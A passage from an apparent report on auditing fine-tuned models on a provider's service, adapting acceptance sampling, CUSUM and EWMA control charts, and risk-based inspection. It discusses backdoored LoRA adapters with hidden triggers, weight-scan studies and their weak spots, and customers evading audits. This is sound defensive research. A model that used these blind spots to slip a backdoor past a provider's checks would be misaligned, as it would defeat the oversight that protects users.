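(1 − f + jθ) / (1 + jθ), for j = 0, 1, ..., k − 1

When θ is zero, this equals (1 − f)^k. As θ rises, more groups contain no defective models, and the defective models are concentrated in the remaining groups. The correlation between two models in the same group is θ/(1 + θ).

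Suppose each customer has 10 models, 1% of all models are defective, audits are perfect, and the provider wants a 95% chance of finding at least one defective model. The table shows how many customers the provider must draw from a large fleet.

| Clustering | Chance that another of the same customer's models is defective, given one that is | Customers to draw | Models to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
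| None | 1% | 30 | 300 |
| θ = 0.25 | 21% | 56 | 560 |
| θ = 0.5 | 34% | 74 | 740 |
| Complete | 100% | 299 | 2,990 |

With complete clustering, auditing a customer's other nine models adds nothing to what the first audit shows. The provider would do better to audit one model from each of 299 customers.

Nobody has published a value of θ for a fine-tuning service. The IPPC says that plant inspectors seldom know it either, and recommends stratified sampling, in which the inspector divides the lot into groups and draws some items from each. A provider could divide its fleet by base model and training method, sample from each group, and spread the sample over as many customers as possible. If it records which customer's model had each confirmed defect, it can estimate the clustering from its own results.

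### What rejecting a lot could mean

A factory can send a bad lot back to its supplier. ISO says its scheme is meant to encourage the producer to improve through the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejection. That pressure works when one producer made the whole lot. If a lot of 1,000 models is 5% defective, blocking it would also block 950 sound models, whose owners can't do anything about the 50 defective ones that belong to other customers.

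Full testing of the group is fairer. It follows Dodge and Romig's rule for rejected lots, under which inspectors also replace any defective items they find. The average number of audits per lot is

n + (1 − P(accept)) · (N − n)

Under the 134-audit plan, with 1,000 models and error-free audits, the average number of models audited is about 163 when 1% are defective and about 933 when 5% are. After defective models are replaced, the average defective fraction would never exceed about 1.3%, however bad the incoming lots were. It would be highest for lots that start out about 2% defective, because better lots have fewer defects and worse ones usually fail and get a full inspection.

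That ceiling depends on finding every defective model in a rejected lot. With a detection rate of 56.2%, auditing every model once in a lot with 50 defective ones would miss about 22 of them. The provider would also have to switch the defective models off or get the customer to retrain them, since it has no stock of sound replacements.

Sometimes the failures will point to a cause that the provider controls. Suppose a sample of 134 models contains eight defective ones, and seven of those are among the 27 trained with a new method. About 26% of the sampled models trained with the new method are defective, compared with about 1% of the rest. The provider could then stop accepting jobs that use the new method and audit the existing models trained with it, while other customers carry on as usual. Here the provider is also a producer because it runs the training process, so the pressure to improve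 that process falls on the party that can change it.

If the defects trace back to one customer, the provider could put that customer's models on hold while it audits them. This uses audits efficiently if defects cluster. In the table's example with θ = 0.25, a customer with one confirmed defective model would have, on average, almost two more among its other nine, compared with fewer than 0.1 among nine models drawn at random from the fleet. The provider should confirm the first defect before imposing a hold, since most flags are wrong when defective models are rare.

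ISO's auditing standard treats rejection similarly. When a sample of a company's records fails, the auditor assumes a higher risk of error and checks more records, while the company keeps operating. For physical lots, the same standard requires everyone involved to agree beforehand what happens after a rejection. It allows reinspection of a failed lot only once the purchaser is satisfied that someone has removed or replaced the defective items. A provider could put equivalent rules in its terms of service, so customers know when a problem elsewhere in their group could lead to an audit or a delay.

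The provider also has to accept the result of its own sample. The IPPC forbids inspectors to draw a second sample in the hope of a different result, unless there is a technical reason such as a mistake in the first draw. Under the 134-audit plan, a lot that is 5% defective has an 8% chance of passing on one sample. If the provider drew a new sample after each failure, up to five samples in all, the lot's chance of passing would rise to about a third.

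## Control charts for a stream of new models

Acceptance sampling evaluates each lot of models after customers have made them. If a new training method weakens safeguards, it can produce defective models for weeks before the lot is evaluated. A control chart tracks the process daily, so the provider can find the cause while it is still affecting new models. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, a textbook chapter, discusses a 1996 US military standard that favors process control over inspection and describes sampling inspection alone as an inefficient way to show that goods meet a contract.

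The provider uses the chart to tell Shewhart's assignable causes from chance variation, which can look like a real change. If customers make 500 models a day and 2% normally fail the screen, the provider will often see swings like seven failures one day and 13 the next when nothing has changed.

### What to plot

The simplest measure is the share of each day's new models that fail the screen. The provider can plot it for the whole service and separately for each base model, training method and group of customers. It can also plot the average rise in harmful-response rate from base model to new model.

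When a change affects every model slightly, the average rise is more sensitive than the failure share. In the invented example used earlier, scores have standard deviations of 4 points between data sets, 2 between seeds and 1.5 from test error. Combined, these give a standard deviation of 4.7 points for a single model but only 0.21 for the mean of 500 models. If a change added half a point to every model's rate, this mean would cross its control limits after about four days on average. If scores follow a normal distribution and 2% of models used to fail, the same change would raise the failure share only to about 2.6%, which a chart of daily failures would take about four weeks to detect. The failure share is the better measure when a fault ruins a few models and doesn't affect the rest, so the provider should plot both.

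To set the limits, the provider needs data from a period of normal operation, usually at least 25 daily samples. It investigates any day outside the provisional limits. If it finds a preventable cause, it removes that day and recalculates the limits. These limits describe what the process usually does, which may not be good enough. In one of the chapter's examples, a factory checked 30 samples of 50 orange juice cans and traced two bad samples to an inexperienced operator and a new batch of cardboard. With those samples removed, the process was close to stable, but 21.5% of its cans were still defective. Managers had to adjust the machine to bring that down to about 11%.

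### A rise from 2% to 3%

Suppose customers make 500 new models a day, 2% usually fail the screen, and then some change raises the failure rate to 3%. The standard chart for a daily share is the p-chart. If p̄ is the usual share and n is the number of models that day, its limits are

p̄ ± 3 · √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

With p̄ = 2% and n = 500, the standard deviation is 0.63 percentage points and the upper limit is 3.88%, so the chart signals on any day with 20 or more failures.

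The usual measure of a chart is its average run length, the mean number of points until it signals. If the days are independent, this is one divided by the daily chance of a signal. While the true rate is 2%, that chance is 0.31%, so the upper limit gives a false alarm about once in 320 days. After the rate rises to 3%, the chance is 12.1%, so the chart takes 8.2 days on average to signal, and more than 16 days in one case out of eight.

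The p-chart is slow because it judges each day separately. Fifteen failures a day for a week would be strong evidence of a change, but no single day would reach 20. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence. If X is the number of failures on day t, the chart plots

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + X − k)

and signals when C exceeds a threshold h. The constant k lies between the usual daily count and the count that the provider wants to detect. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, another textbook chapter, gives the rule k = (μ₁ − μ₀)/ln(μ₁/μ₀). For a rise from 10 failures a day to 15, k is 12.3, which rounds to 12.

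With h = 11, the CUSUM chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 days by exact calculation, slightly less often than the p-chart. It detects the rise to 3% in 4.6 days on average, compared with 8.2 days for the p-chart. The probability of a signal within eight days of the change is 93% for the CUSUM chart and 64% for the p-chart.

For example, daily counts of 11, 9, 16, 14, 13 and 17 give sums of 0, 0, 4, 6, 7 and 12. The CUSUM chart signals on the sixth day, although every count is below 20. The sum was last zero on the second day, which suggests that the change began on the third. Failures have averaged 15 a day since then, so the provider can estimate the new rate at 3%. The screen has already blocked the models that failed, but whatever made more models fail has probably also produced more defective models that passed. The provider should therefore recheck the models that passed from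 the third day onward.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, which dates from 1959, works similarly but gradually forgets old results. It plots

z(t) = λx(t) + (1 − λ)z(t − 1)

where x is the day's failure share and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest day. Once the chart has run for a while, its limits are p̄ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)), where σ is the standard deviation of a single day's share and L sets the false-alarm rate. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the upper limit in the example is 2.61%.

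*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares average run lengths for normally distributed measurements. "Shewhart" here means a chart that, like the p-chart, tests each point separately.

| Size of the change, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
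| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The rise from 2% to 3% is a change of 1.6 standard deviations, and the CUSUM and EWMA charts detect a change of that size clearly faster than the Shewhart chart. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large changes, such as when a broken training method ruins most of a day's models. Factories therefore often run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM chart together.

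After fixing a fault, the provider can restart the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero, so that it signals sooner if the fix has failed. In the chapter's example, this cuts the average time to detect a change of one standard deviation from 10.4 points to 6.4. The time between false alarms falls only from 465 points to 430.

These run lengths assume that the provider knows the usual rate exactly. An estimate from 25 days, or 12,500 models, has a standard error of 0.125 percentage points. If the true rate is 2% but the estimate is one standard error too low, the p-chart signals at 19 failures and gives a false alarm every 151 days instead of every 320. The provider should use a longer baseline or wider limits.

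The calculations also treat the 500 models as independent. If one customer trains 30 models on the same data in an afternoon, they may all fail together, and false alarms will be much more common than the formula predicts. The provider can count only one model per data set each day, or it can base the limits on how much the share has varied between consecutive days.

### When the mix of customers changes

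The overall failure rate can rise even if no kind of model has become worse. Suppose 8% of models trained on computer code fail the screen, compared with 1% of all others. If one new model in seven is trained on code, the overall failure rate is 2%. If a marketing campaign attracts programmers and the share of code models doubles to two in seven, the rate rises to 3%. The CUSUM chart will signal as fast as before, but an engineer who looks for a fault in the training process won't find one.

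Hospitals have the same problem when they monitor surgeons, because a surgeon who takes on sicker patients will lose more of them. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart, which Steiner and other colleagues first proposed in 2000. It handles patients one at a time and compares each result with that patient's expected risk. Applied to derived models, the chart adds a score for each new model and resets to zero if the sum goes negative. If p is the model's expected chance of failing, the score is

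ln(R / (1 − p + Rp)) if it fails, or ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp)) if it passes

R is the factor by which the odds of failure rise in the shift the provider wants to detect, and a common choice is 2, a doubling. In the example, if the expected chance of failure was 1%, a failure adds 0.68 to the sum and a pass subtracts 0.010. If it was 8%, a failure adds 0.62 and a pass subtracts 0.077. The extra models trained on code bring more failures, but each pass among them also subtracts more, so the sum doesn't tend to climb unless models fail more often than expected.

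Resetting to zero prevents a long run of good results from hiding a later problem. Steiner and Woodall compared their chart with a popular display that simply adds up expected minus observed deaths. They simulated surgeons who lost six patients in a row after more than 90 operations at the expected death rate of 10%. Just after the sixth death, the risk-adjusted chart was above its limit in every simulation, while the other display had crossed its limit in only 32%. A provider can't copy the surgical limits, because one of their charts gives a false alarm about once every 1,300 patients, and a service with 500 new models a day would reach 1,300 models in less than three days.

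The expected risks come from a statistical model of past results. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* (Wittenberg, 2022) uses 2,218 heart operations at a British hospital to relate a patient's chance of dying within 30 days to a standard risk score. The chance is 2.5% at a score of 0 and 20% at a score of 30. A provider could fit the same kind of model to past screening results, with the base model and the type of training data as risk factors.

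Risk adjustment doesn't completely remove the effect of the mix. Across more than 100,000 simulated scenarios, Wittenberg found that a change in the mix of patients could almost double the number of false alarms, which tended to be more frequent when the average risk was lower. One solution is to recalculate the control limit at each step by simulating thousands of results from the current expected risks and setting the limit so that the chance of a false alarm stays constant.

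Adjustment can also hide real problems. If the provider treats a new training method as a risk factor, the expected failure rate will include the failures that method causes, and the chart will stop signaling them. The provider should adjust for what customers bring, such as their type of data, but not for anything it controls. It should also chart the unadjusted rate, because a fleet with more defective models is more dangerous to the public whatever the reason.

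### A thousand charts

Separate charts help because an overall chart can dilute a local fault, just as a mixed lot can. Suppose 25 of the 500 daily models use a new training method, and their failure rate jumps from 2% to 10%. The overall rate rises only to 2.4%, so the overall p-chart takes about seven weeks to signal, while a separate p-chart for the new method takes about two days. The separate chart gives more false alarms, about one every 75 days, because the three-sigma formula works poorly when the expected count is below one.

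The number of false alarms grows with the number of charts. When nothing has changed, a three-sigma chart of normally distributed data has an average run length of 370, meaning it gives a false alarm about once every 370 points. A provider that runs 1,000 such charts, each with one new point a day, would get about 2.7 false alarms a day. Only about one day in 15 would pass without any, and staff would soon learn to ignore the charts.

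If the provider wants only one false alarm a month from all 1,000 charts, each chart needs an average run length of about 30,000 days. In the 2% to 3% example, a p-chart would then need 25 failures in a day to signal, and it would take 99 days on average to detect the change. A CUSUM chart with its threshold raised from 11 to 23 would have a similar false-alarm rate, but its average delay would grow only from 4.6 days to about 8.6. The p-chart is so much slower because it signals only after an extremely unusual day, while a few more moderately bad days are enough to trigger the CUSUM chart. A provider with many charts therefore has a much stronger reason to use CUSUM than a provider with one.

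The provider could also use the false discovery procedure described for audits. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends versions of it that work on continuous streams of results. Seeing which charts signal together can also help the provider find the cause. If every chart for one base model signals in the same week, the cause is probably in that base model. If charts signal across the whole service, the test itself may have changed.

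### Separating a change in the models from a change in the test

A new judge model or a new set of prompts can raise the failure rate overnight, as may have happened to the OpenAI customer whose old data suddenly produced a failing model. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* advises factories to define the measurement so that its meaning won't change. A provider whose test relies on other AI models can't guarantee that, so it should regularly retest a fixed set of reference models, as suggested earlier.

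Suppose an operator keeps 20 derived models with unchanged weights and tests each one every day with 400 fresh prompts. This adds 4% to the work of testing 500 new models in the same way. With a test error of 1.5 points per model, the average of all 20 has a standard deviation of 0.34 points. If a new judge raises every score by 1 point, the average rises by about three standard deviations, and a Shewhart chart of the average will signal after about two days.

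When the chart for new models signals and the reference chart doesn't, the new models have probably changed. If both rise by a similar amount, a change in the test is more likely the cause. The provider should then correct the test and recheck the models it has blocked since the change began. If the reference scores fall while the new models' scores stay level, the test may have become more lenient, hiding a real decline in the new models.

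The set of reference models should include some with unusual output formats, which judges can misread, and some near the pass limit, where a small change in the test alters the most verdicts. Before a base model is retired, the provider should run its replacement alongside it for a few weeks to avoid a break in the record.

A provider can narrow down the cause by saving a few thousand old answers and having the judge score them again. If those scores change, the judge has changed. If they stay the same but the reference models' scores change, the provider should check the prompts and the software that runs the models. Before a planned update, the provider can score the same models with the old and new tests, then reset the limits on every chart.

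### Control charts on deployed machine-learning systems

Researchers already use control charts to check whether predictive models still work after deployment. The example closest to a provider's needs is *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026). Its CUSUM chart, which generalizes the surgical one, tests whether events happen as often as a model predicts. In one set of simulations, the chart signaled after 234 predictions on average when the predictions were accurate, and after 37 when the true odds were twice those predicted. The paper also applies the chart to a neural network that distinguishes vehicles from animals in photographs. When the network's probabilities were corrected, the chart stayed within its limits for all 7,500 test images. The method needs only predictions and outcomes, so a provider could use it to check whether its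 forecasts of which models will fail are still accurate.

Charts based on error rates can miss changes. Wu and Apley (2026) point out in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* that the relationship a model has learned can change while its overall accuracy stays the same. Their chart follows the direction in which each new observation would push the model's parameters. These pushes average out to about zero until the relationship changes. Similarly, the total share of a provider's models that fail may not change if fewer fail on violent content and more fail on self-harm, so each category needs its own chart.

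Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, consider how to detect changes that affect only some inputs when few predictions can be checked. They divide the checks between kinds of input where errors have been large and kinds that have not been checked recently, and monitor the results with EWMA charts. They tested the method on British electricity prices.

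Dolin and colleagues cite earlier work that used CUSUM charts to detect changes in the data that medical AI systems receive. They also cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

None of these studies applies a control chart to a language model, and Dolin and colleagues explicitly exclude language models. The studies also follow one model as the world around it changes, whereas a provider would follow a stream of different models. The provider's task is easier in one respect, because a provider gets a result as soon as it runs the screen, while a hospital may wait months to learn whether a prediction was right. However, the provider's result is only as reliable as the judge.

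### What a control chart misses

A control chart can miss a slow decline in quality if the provider keeps updating the chart's limits. Suppose the failure rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, and the provider recalculates the baseline every month from the latest data. The chart may never give a clear signal, even though the rate reaches 4.4% after two years. The provider should keep the original baseline unless it has a documented reason to change it.

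A single harmful model among a normal day's 500 has almost no effect on the chart. If it fails the screen, the count rises from 10 to 11, which is about a third of a standard deviation, and the provider has already blocked the model. If it passes because the customer has hidden the harmful behavior behind a trigger, the count doesn't change, even if the customer adds one such model every day for a year. To find these models, the provider has to examine models individually.

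## Choosing models for inspection by risk

A provider can use a random sample to estimate how many models in its fleet are defective, but the sample will include few of the defective ones. If 44 models in a fleet of 10,000 are defective, a random sample of 1,000 will include about four of them. To find more, the provider has to start with models that are likely to be defective or whose defects would do the most damage.

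Risk-based inspection ranks items by the product of those two quantities:

risk = probability that the model is defective × harm if it is defective

Suppose a provider rates harm from 1 to 100. A model with a 5% chance of being defective and a harm rating of 2 has a risk of 0.1. A model with a 0.5% chance and a rating of 40 has a risk of 0.2, so the provider audits the second model first, although it is only a tenth as likely to be defective.

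### How the FDA ranks drug factories

Since 2005, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used risk to choose which drug factories to inspect routinely. Before that, it mainly followed a rule to inspect American factories every two years. In 2012 Congress replaced the fixed interval with a schedule based on risk, which covers foreign factories too. FDA's *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2023) describes the procedure. The agency gives every factory a risk score, ranks the factories, and selects as many from the top of the list as its inspectors can visit.

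Wan's *CDER Site Selection Model* groups the score's factors under six headings. The last column of the table lists suggested equivalents for derived models.

| Factor | For a drug factory | For a derived model |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance history | Results of past inspections | The customer's record of failed screens and confirmed defects |
| Inherent product risk | Sterile drugs, or drugs with a narrow range of safe doses | Capability of the base model, and the tools attached to the derived model |
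| Facility type | Manufacturer, packager or laboratory | Training method |
| Time since last inspection | Years since the last routine visit | Time since the provider last audited one of the customer's models |
| Hazard signals | Recalls and reports of faulty products | Suspicious training data, complaints from users, scans of the weights |
| Exposure | Number of patients | Number of users |

A model's base capability and tools mostly affect how much harm it can do. A small model that has lost its safeguards may not be capable enough to help with anything very dangerous, while a model that can run code or send email can do damage without a person acting on its answers. The number of users measures exposure well when a customer has weakened a model's safeguards by accident, but a customer who wants a harmful model for private use needs only one user. The provider should therefore estimate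 the harm from accidents and from misuse separately and add them, so that a small number of users doesn't bring the risk score close to zero.

The FDA's manual lists the factors but not their weights, which come from the agency's data, expert judgment or both. The agency uses statistics to check whether the factors are related to outcomes, and reviews the weights every year. A provider would probably have to set its first weights by judgment alone and correct them as audit results came in.

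The FDA handles some factories outside the ranking. It inspects any factory that has never had a routine inspection, whatever its score. It also removes factories with the worst result at their last inspection from the routine list and leaves their reinspection to its enforcement process. A provider with hundreds of new models a day couldn't audit them all, but it might be able to audit the first model from each new customer. It could also handle customers with confirmed serious violations separately, so they don't use up the routine audit budget.

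### Scanning the weights

A good signal for ranking has to take little enough compute to collect from every model. One candidate is a scan of the adapter's weights, which doesn't require running the model. The change that an adapter makes to a table of weights, the product BA, can be split into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Teaching a model to respond to a hidden trigger is a narrow task, so it might concentrate the strength in one pattern more than ordinary training does.

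*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on three open models with two to three billion weights. The researchers took four tables of weights from one layer of each adapter and calculated five statistics for each table, including the largest singular value and how evenly the strength was spread. They trained a simple classifier on these 20 numbers to separate benign from poisoned adapters. For each base model, they used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration, and another 50 of each for testing. The classifier labeled all 300 test adapters correctly.

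The test set was much more uniform than a real fleet. Its poisoned adapters had the same two kinds of trigger and the same shares of poisoned training data as those in the calibration set. Its benign adapters came from four of the eight public data sets that the researchers had used for calibration. Rank and layer were fixed, and half of the test adapters were poisoned. The researchers also assumed that the attacker wasn't trying to evade the scan. Even for adapters like these, finding no false positives among 150 benign ones is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 2%.

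Later tests give more reason for caution. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tried the same kind of scan on poisoned and clean adapters from a public library. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and the scan scored between about 0.37 and 0.64. It did little better when tested on the same attack it was trained on. The test is a bit unfair to the scan, because the library supplies only two of the four tables the scan was designed to read.

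Pitzalis and colleagues' own scan, which reads many layers, scored at least 0.998 on attacks it had been trained on and between 0.60 and 0.996 on others. Results also vary between base models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that weight statistics that separated poisoned from clean adapters almost perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion weights scored only 0.53 to 0.70 on one with 7 billion. A provider would have to recalibrate a scan for each base model, and it might still not work.

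A scan may be better at identifying what an adapter was trained on. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a way to find, without generating any images, image-generator adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material. The researchers trained the scan only on harmless substitutes, such as adapters for faces of different ages. The scan uses the direction of the strongest pattern in each layer instead of its strength. It distinguished adapters trained on children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.993. It didn't confidently assign an age group to any of 627 adapters for unrelated subjects such as birds and textures.

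That is stronger evidence about false alarms than the earlier study's results on 150 benign adapters, but it comes from image models. Each adapter also had a single subject, whereas a customer's data may cover many. When the researchers hid the age-related training behind a trigger word, the AUROC fell to 0.83. They surveyed 63,288 public image adapters and found detailed training records for only 21%. A scan is therefore most useful where the provider can't rely on a description of the training data. Providers that hold the data itself can have an auditing agent read it, and in Egler and colleagues' tests the training data was the most useful source.

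An imperfect scan can still improve the ranking. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models are defective, and a scan flags half of the defective models and 5% of the sound ones. Auditing the 545 flagged models would reach 50 defective ones, compared with five or six in a random sample of the same size.

### Dividing 1,000 audits

In a hypothetical example, a provider can do 1,000 deep audits on a fleet of 10,000 models. Its risk score puts 500 models in a high-risk group, of which 5% are defective, and 9,500 in a low-risk group, of which 0.2% are defective. The provider audits all the high-risk models and a random 500 of the others.

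| Group | Models | Defective | Defective models reached by this plan | Reached by 1,000 random audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 500 | 25 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Low-risk | 9,500 | 19 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 44 | 26 | 4.4 |

The plan selects six times as many defective models for inspection as random choice would. If inspection detects 56.2% of defective models and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones, as in Egler and colleagues' work, the provider would catch about 15 defective models instead of two or three. It would also flag about 10 sound models with either method, so the share of flags that are correct would rise from 20% to 60%.

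If the score were worthless and both groups had the same defective fraction, the plan would still inspect about four defective models, as many as random choice would. It would do worse only if the high-risk group were safer than the rest, which could happen if customers with harmful models learned to imitate low-risk ones.

The example leaves out harm. A high-risk model here is 25 times as likely to be defective as a low-risk one, so a low-risk model should be inspected first only if a defect in it would do more than 25 times as much harm. That could be true of a model with a million users and permission to make payments.

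### Evidence from workplace inspections

The best evidence on choosing what to inspect comes from regulators who also have too few inspectors. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of workplaces. Each year from 1999 to 2014, OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates as part of one program. If a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software randomly chose which ones the office should inspect.

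*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses this lottery to compare similar workplaces with and without an inspection. It estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. But Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, points out in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* that the analysis planned in advance found a reduction of only 3% among workplaces chosen for inspection, just short of statistical significance.

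Johnson and colleagues then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections. The program had ranked workplaces by their injuries in a single year. Ranking them by their average over four years would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most injuries predicted by a machine-learning model would have prevented 2.1 times as many, and choosing those with the largest predicted benefit from an inspection would have prevented 2.2 times as many. These gains are estimates because OSHA never tried the rules, but Johnson and colleagues found similar benefits when they trained the models only on earlier years and applied them to later ones.

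*Improving Regulatory Targeting* (Conversable Economist, 2024) points out that a simple average over several years provides most of the gain, because one bad year can be bad luck. A provider could similarly average a customer's results over many models instead of using the latest screen score. This rule would also be easier to explain to customers than a machine-learning model.

The rule based on the benefit of inspection also gives more weight to audits whose results the provider can act on, which the product of probability and harm leaves out. A model that a customer is about to download should therefore be inspected before an equally risky one that will stay on the provider's servers, since the provider can more easily fix the first model before the download than after it.

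### Why some audits must stay random

In the allocation example, the 500 audits of low-risk models cover only one defective model and have about a 50% chance of catching it. If the provider instead audited every high-risk model a second time, it would catch up to six more defective models, though fewer if the second audit tended to miss the same faults as the first. A provider that cared only about catching defects this month would therefore never audit a low-risk model.

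But then the provider couldn't tell whether the low-risk group contained 19 defective models or 900. The score also couldn't improve. Suppose it rates models trained on recipes as very safe, and someone finds a way to hide harmful training in recipes. If the provider never audits those models, its records will contain no defects in them, and a score fitted to those records will keep rating them as safe. NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual for plant inspectors, makes the related point that agencies have long treated inspection mainly as a way to keep pests out and neglected its value as a source of information about risk.

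To estimate the defective fraction of the whole fleet, the provider can't simply pool the results. In the example it would find 26 defective models in 1,000 perfect audits, or 2.6%, when the true figure is 0.44%. The pooled figure is too high because half of the audits went to a group that makes up only 5% of the fleet. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard correction in 1952. If model i had a probability pᵢ of selection, and yᵢ is 1 if the audit found it defective and 0 if not, the estimated number of defective models is

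T = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ, summed over the audited models

Every high-risk model had a selection probability of 1, so each of the 25 defective ones counts once. Each low-risk model had a probability of 500/9,500, or 1 in 19, so the one defective model found among them counts 19 times. The total is 25 + 19 = 44, which is correct. The formula works only if every model has some chance of selection and the provider records that chance at the time of selection.

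The estimate would often be less accurate than this by chance. The low-risk sample contains no defective models about 36% of the time, and the estimate is then 25. Across repeated samples, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 18 models, compared with about 20 for 1,000 random audits. The plan therefore inspects six times as many defective models, and its estimate is no less accurate.

Cutting the random audits of low-risk models from 500 to 100 would make the estimate of how many are defective much less precise. The standard deviation of the estimate would be about 42, almost as large as the number itself. If none of the 100 audited models were defective, there could still be about 280 defective models in the low-risk group. The provider can improve the estimate by combining several months of random audits if the fleet hasn't changed much.

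The weights also magnify mistakes. At a 1% false positive rate, the 500 low-risk audits would produce about five false flags, and each would falsely add 19 defective models to the total. A person should therefore confirm every flag from the random share before it enters the calculation. The provider must then divide the confirmed total by the detection rate to account for defects the audits missed.

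The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 tax returns a year, chosen at random within categories, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It chooses other returns by risk to collect money. It trains one of its main risk scores on the random audits, not the risk-based ones.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. It used random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the true result was known, to simulate a program that could choose 600 returns a year. The table shows averages over 20 runs. "Bias" is how far the average estimate was from the true amount of underreported tax, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the estimates.

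| Way of choosing returns | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amounts, with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive sampling sorts returns into groups by predicted amount and draws more from the high groups, but it leaves every return some chance of selection. The researchers could therefore use the Horvitz–Thompson formula, which removes the bias. The method lost about 5% of the revenue, and its estimates were much less stable. A provider that wanted to publish a defective fraction would need to use a setting with more random audits or average over a longer period.

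Choosing only the highest predictions found the most money, but every method in the simulation started with two years of purely random audits, so the result does not show that random audits are unnecessary for training a score. A provider that began with risk-based selection would have no such data. Tax returns also change less abruptly than attacks on a fine-tuning service, where a new technique could make last year's predictions useless.

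### Fairness to customers in high-risk groups

In the example's high-risk group, 475 of the 500 models are sound. The provider audits all of them, while a sound low-risk model has a 1 in 19 chance of an audit. If the false positive rate is the same for both groups, a sound high-risk model is 19 times as likely to be falsely flagged. This difference is easier to justify if an audit does not burden the customer. The provider can keep the model running during the audit and act only on confirmed defects.

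The choice of factors matters more. Since 2022, American law has required the FDA to consider the record of other factories in the same country or region, so a well-run factory can move up the inspection list because of its neighbors. A provider could similarly score customers by country or industry. Such a factor may help predict defects in a new customer's models when there is no record, but the customer can't change it.

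One compromise is to let the customer's own record gradually replace the group's. Suppose 5% of models in a group are defective, and the provider starts as if it had already audited 20 of the customer's models and found one defective. After 20 clean audits, the customer's expected defect rate falls to 1/40, or 2.5%. After 80, it falls to 1%. Because a dishonest customer could build up a clean record on purpose, a good record should reduce the number of audits without ending them.

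Risk scores can also differ between equally risky groups because the provider audited one group more. Suppose two groups have 1,000 models each, and 1% of each group is defective. If the provider audits 500 from the first group and 50 from the second, it will find about five defective models in the first and probably one or none in the second. A score based on the number of confirmed defects would be about ten times higher for the first group, leading the provider to audit that group even more. The provider should instead use defects per audit and compare the groups using randomly chosen models. If the score predicts a rate of 5% for a group and random audits find 1%, the provider should lower the score.

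Inspectors may also prefer cases that are easy to prove. Conversable Economist describes how the IRS audits many low-income people who claim a particular tax credit, because computers can easily show that a claim is wrong, even though there is little money to recover. In Henderson and colleagues' simulations, the methods that found more money chose more people with high incomes. An auditing agent might also find faults easiest to confirm in small customers' models with short, simple data sets. If the provider judged its program by the number of confirmed defects, those customers would get most of the audits, even if a fault in a large customer's model could harm far more people.

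The FDA aims to inspect factories with equal risk scores equally often, whatever type of drug they make. A provider could adopt the same rule and check it by comparing how often it audits large and small customers with similar scores. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, a summary of their research in The Regulatory Review, Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning scores raise concerns about transparency and fairness. A provider can't publish the exact weights in its risk score without helping people evade audits, but it can tell customers which factors it uses and let them correct errors in their own records.

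## Customers who try to pass inspection with a harmful model

Sampling plans and control charts assume that defects arise independently of the inspection plan, as when a worn tool spoils parts. Deliberate misuse breaks this assumption, because an attacker chooses a defect that the inspection misses. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, raised this problem for treaty inspectors, who have to allow for a country that tampers with the items to make a violation harder to detect. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, separate inspection games from quality control because quality control has no strategic adversary.

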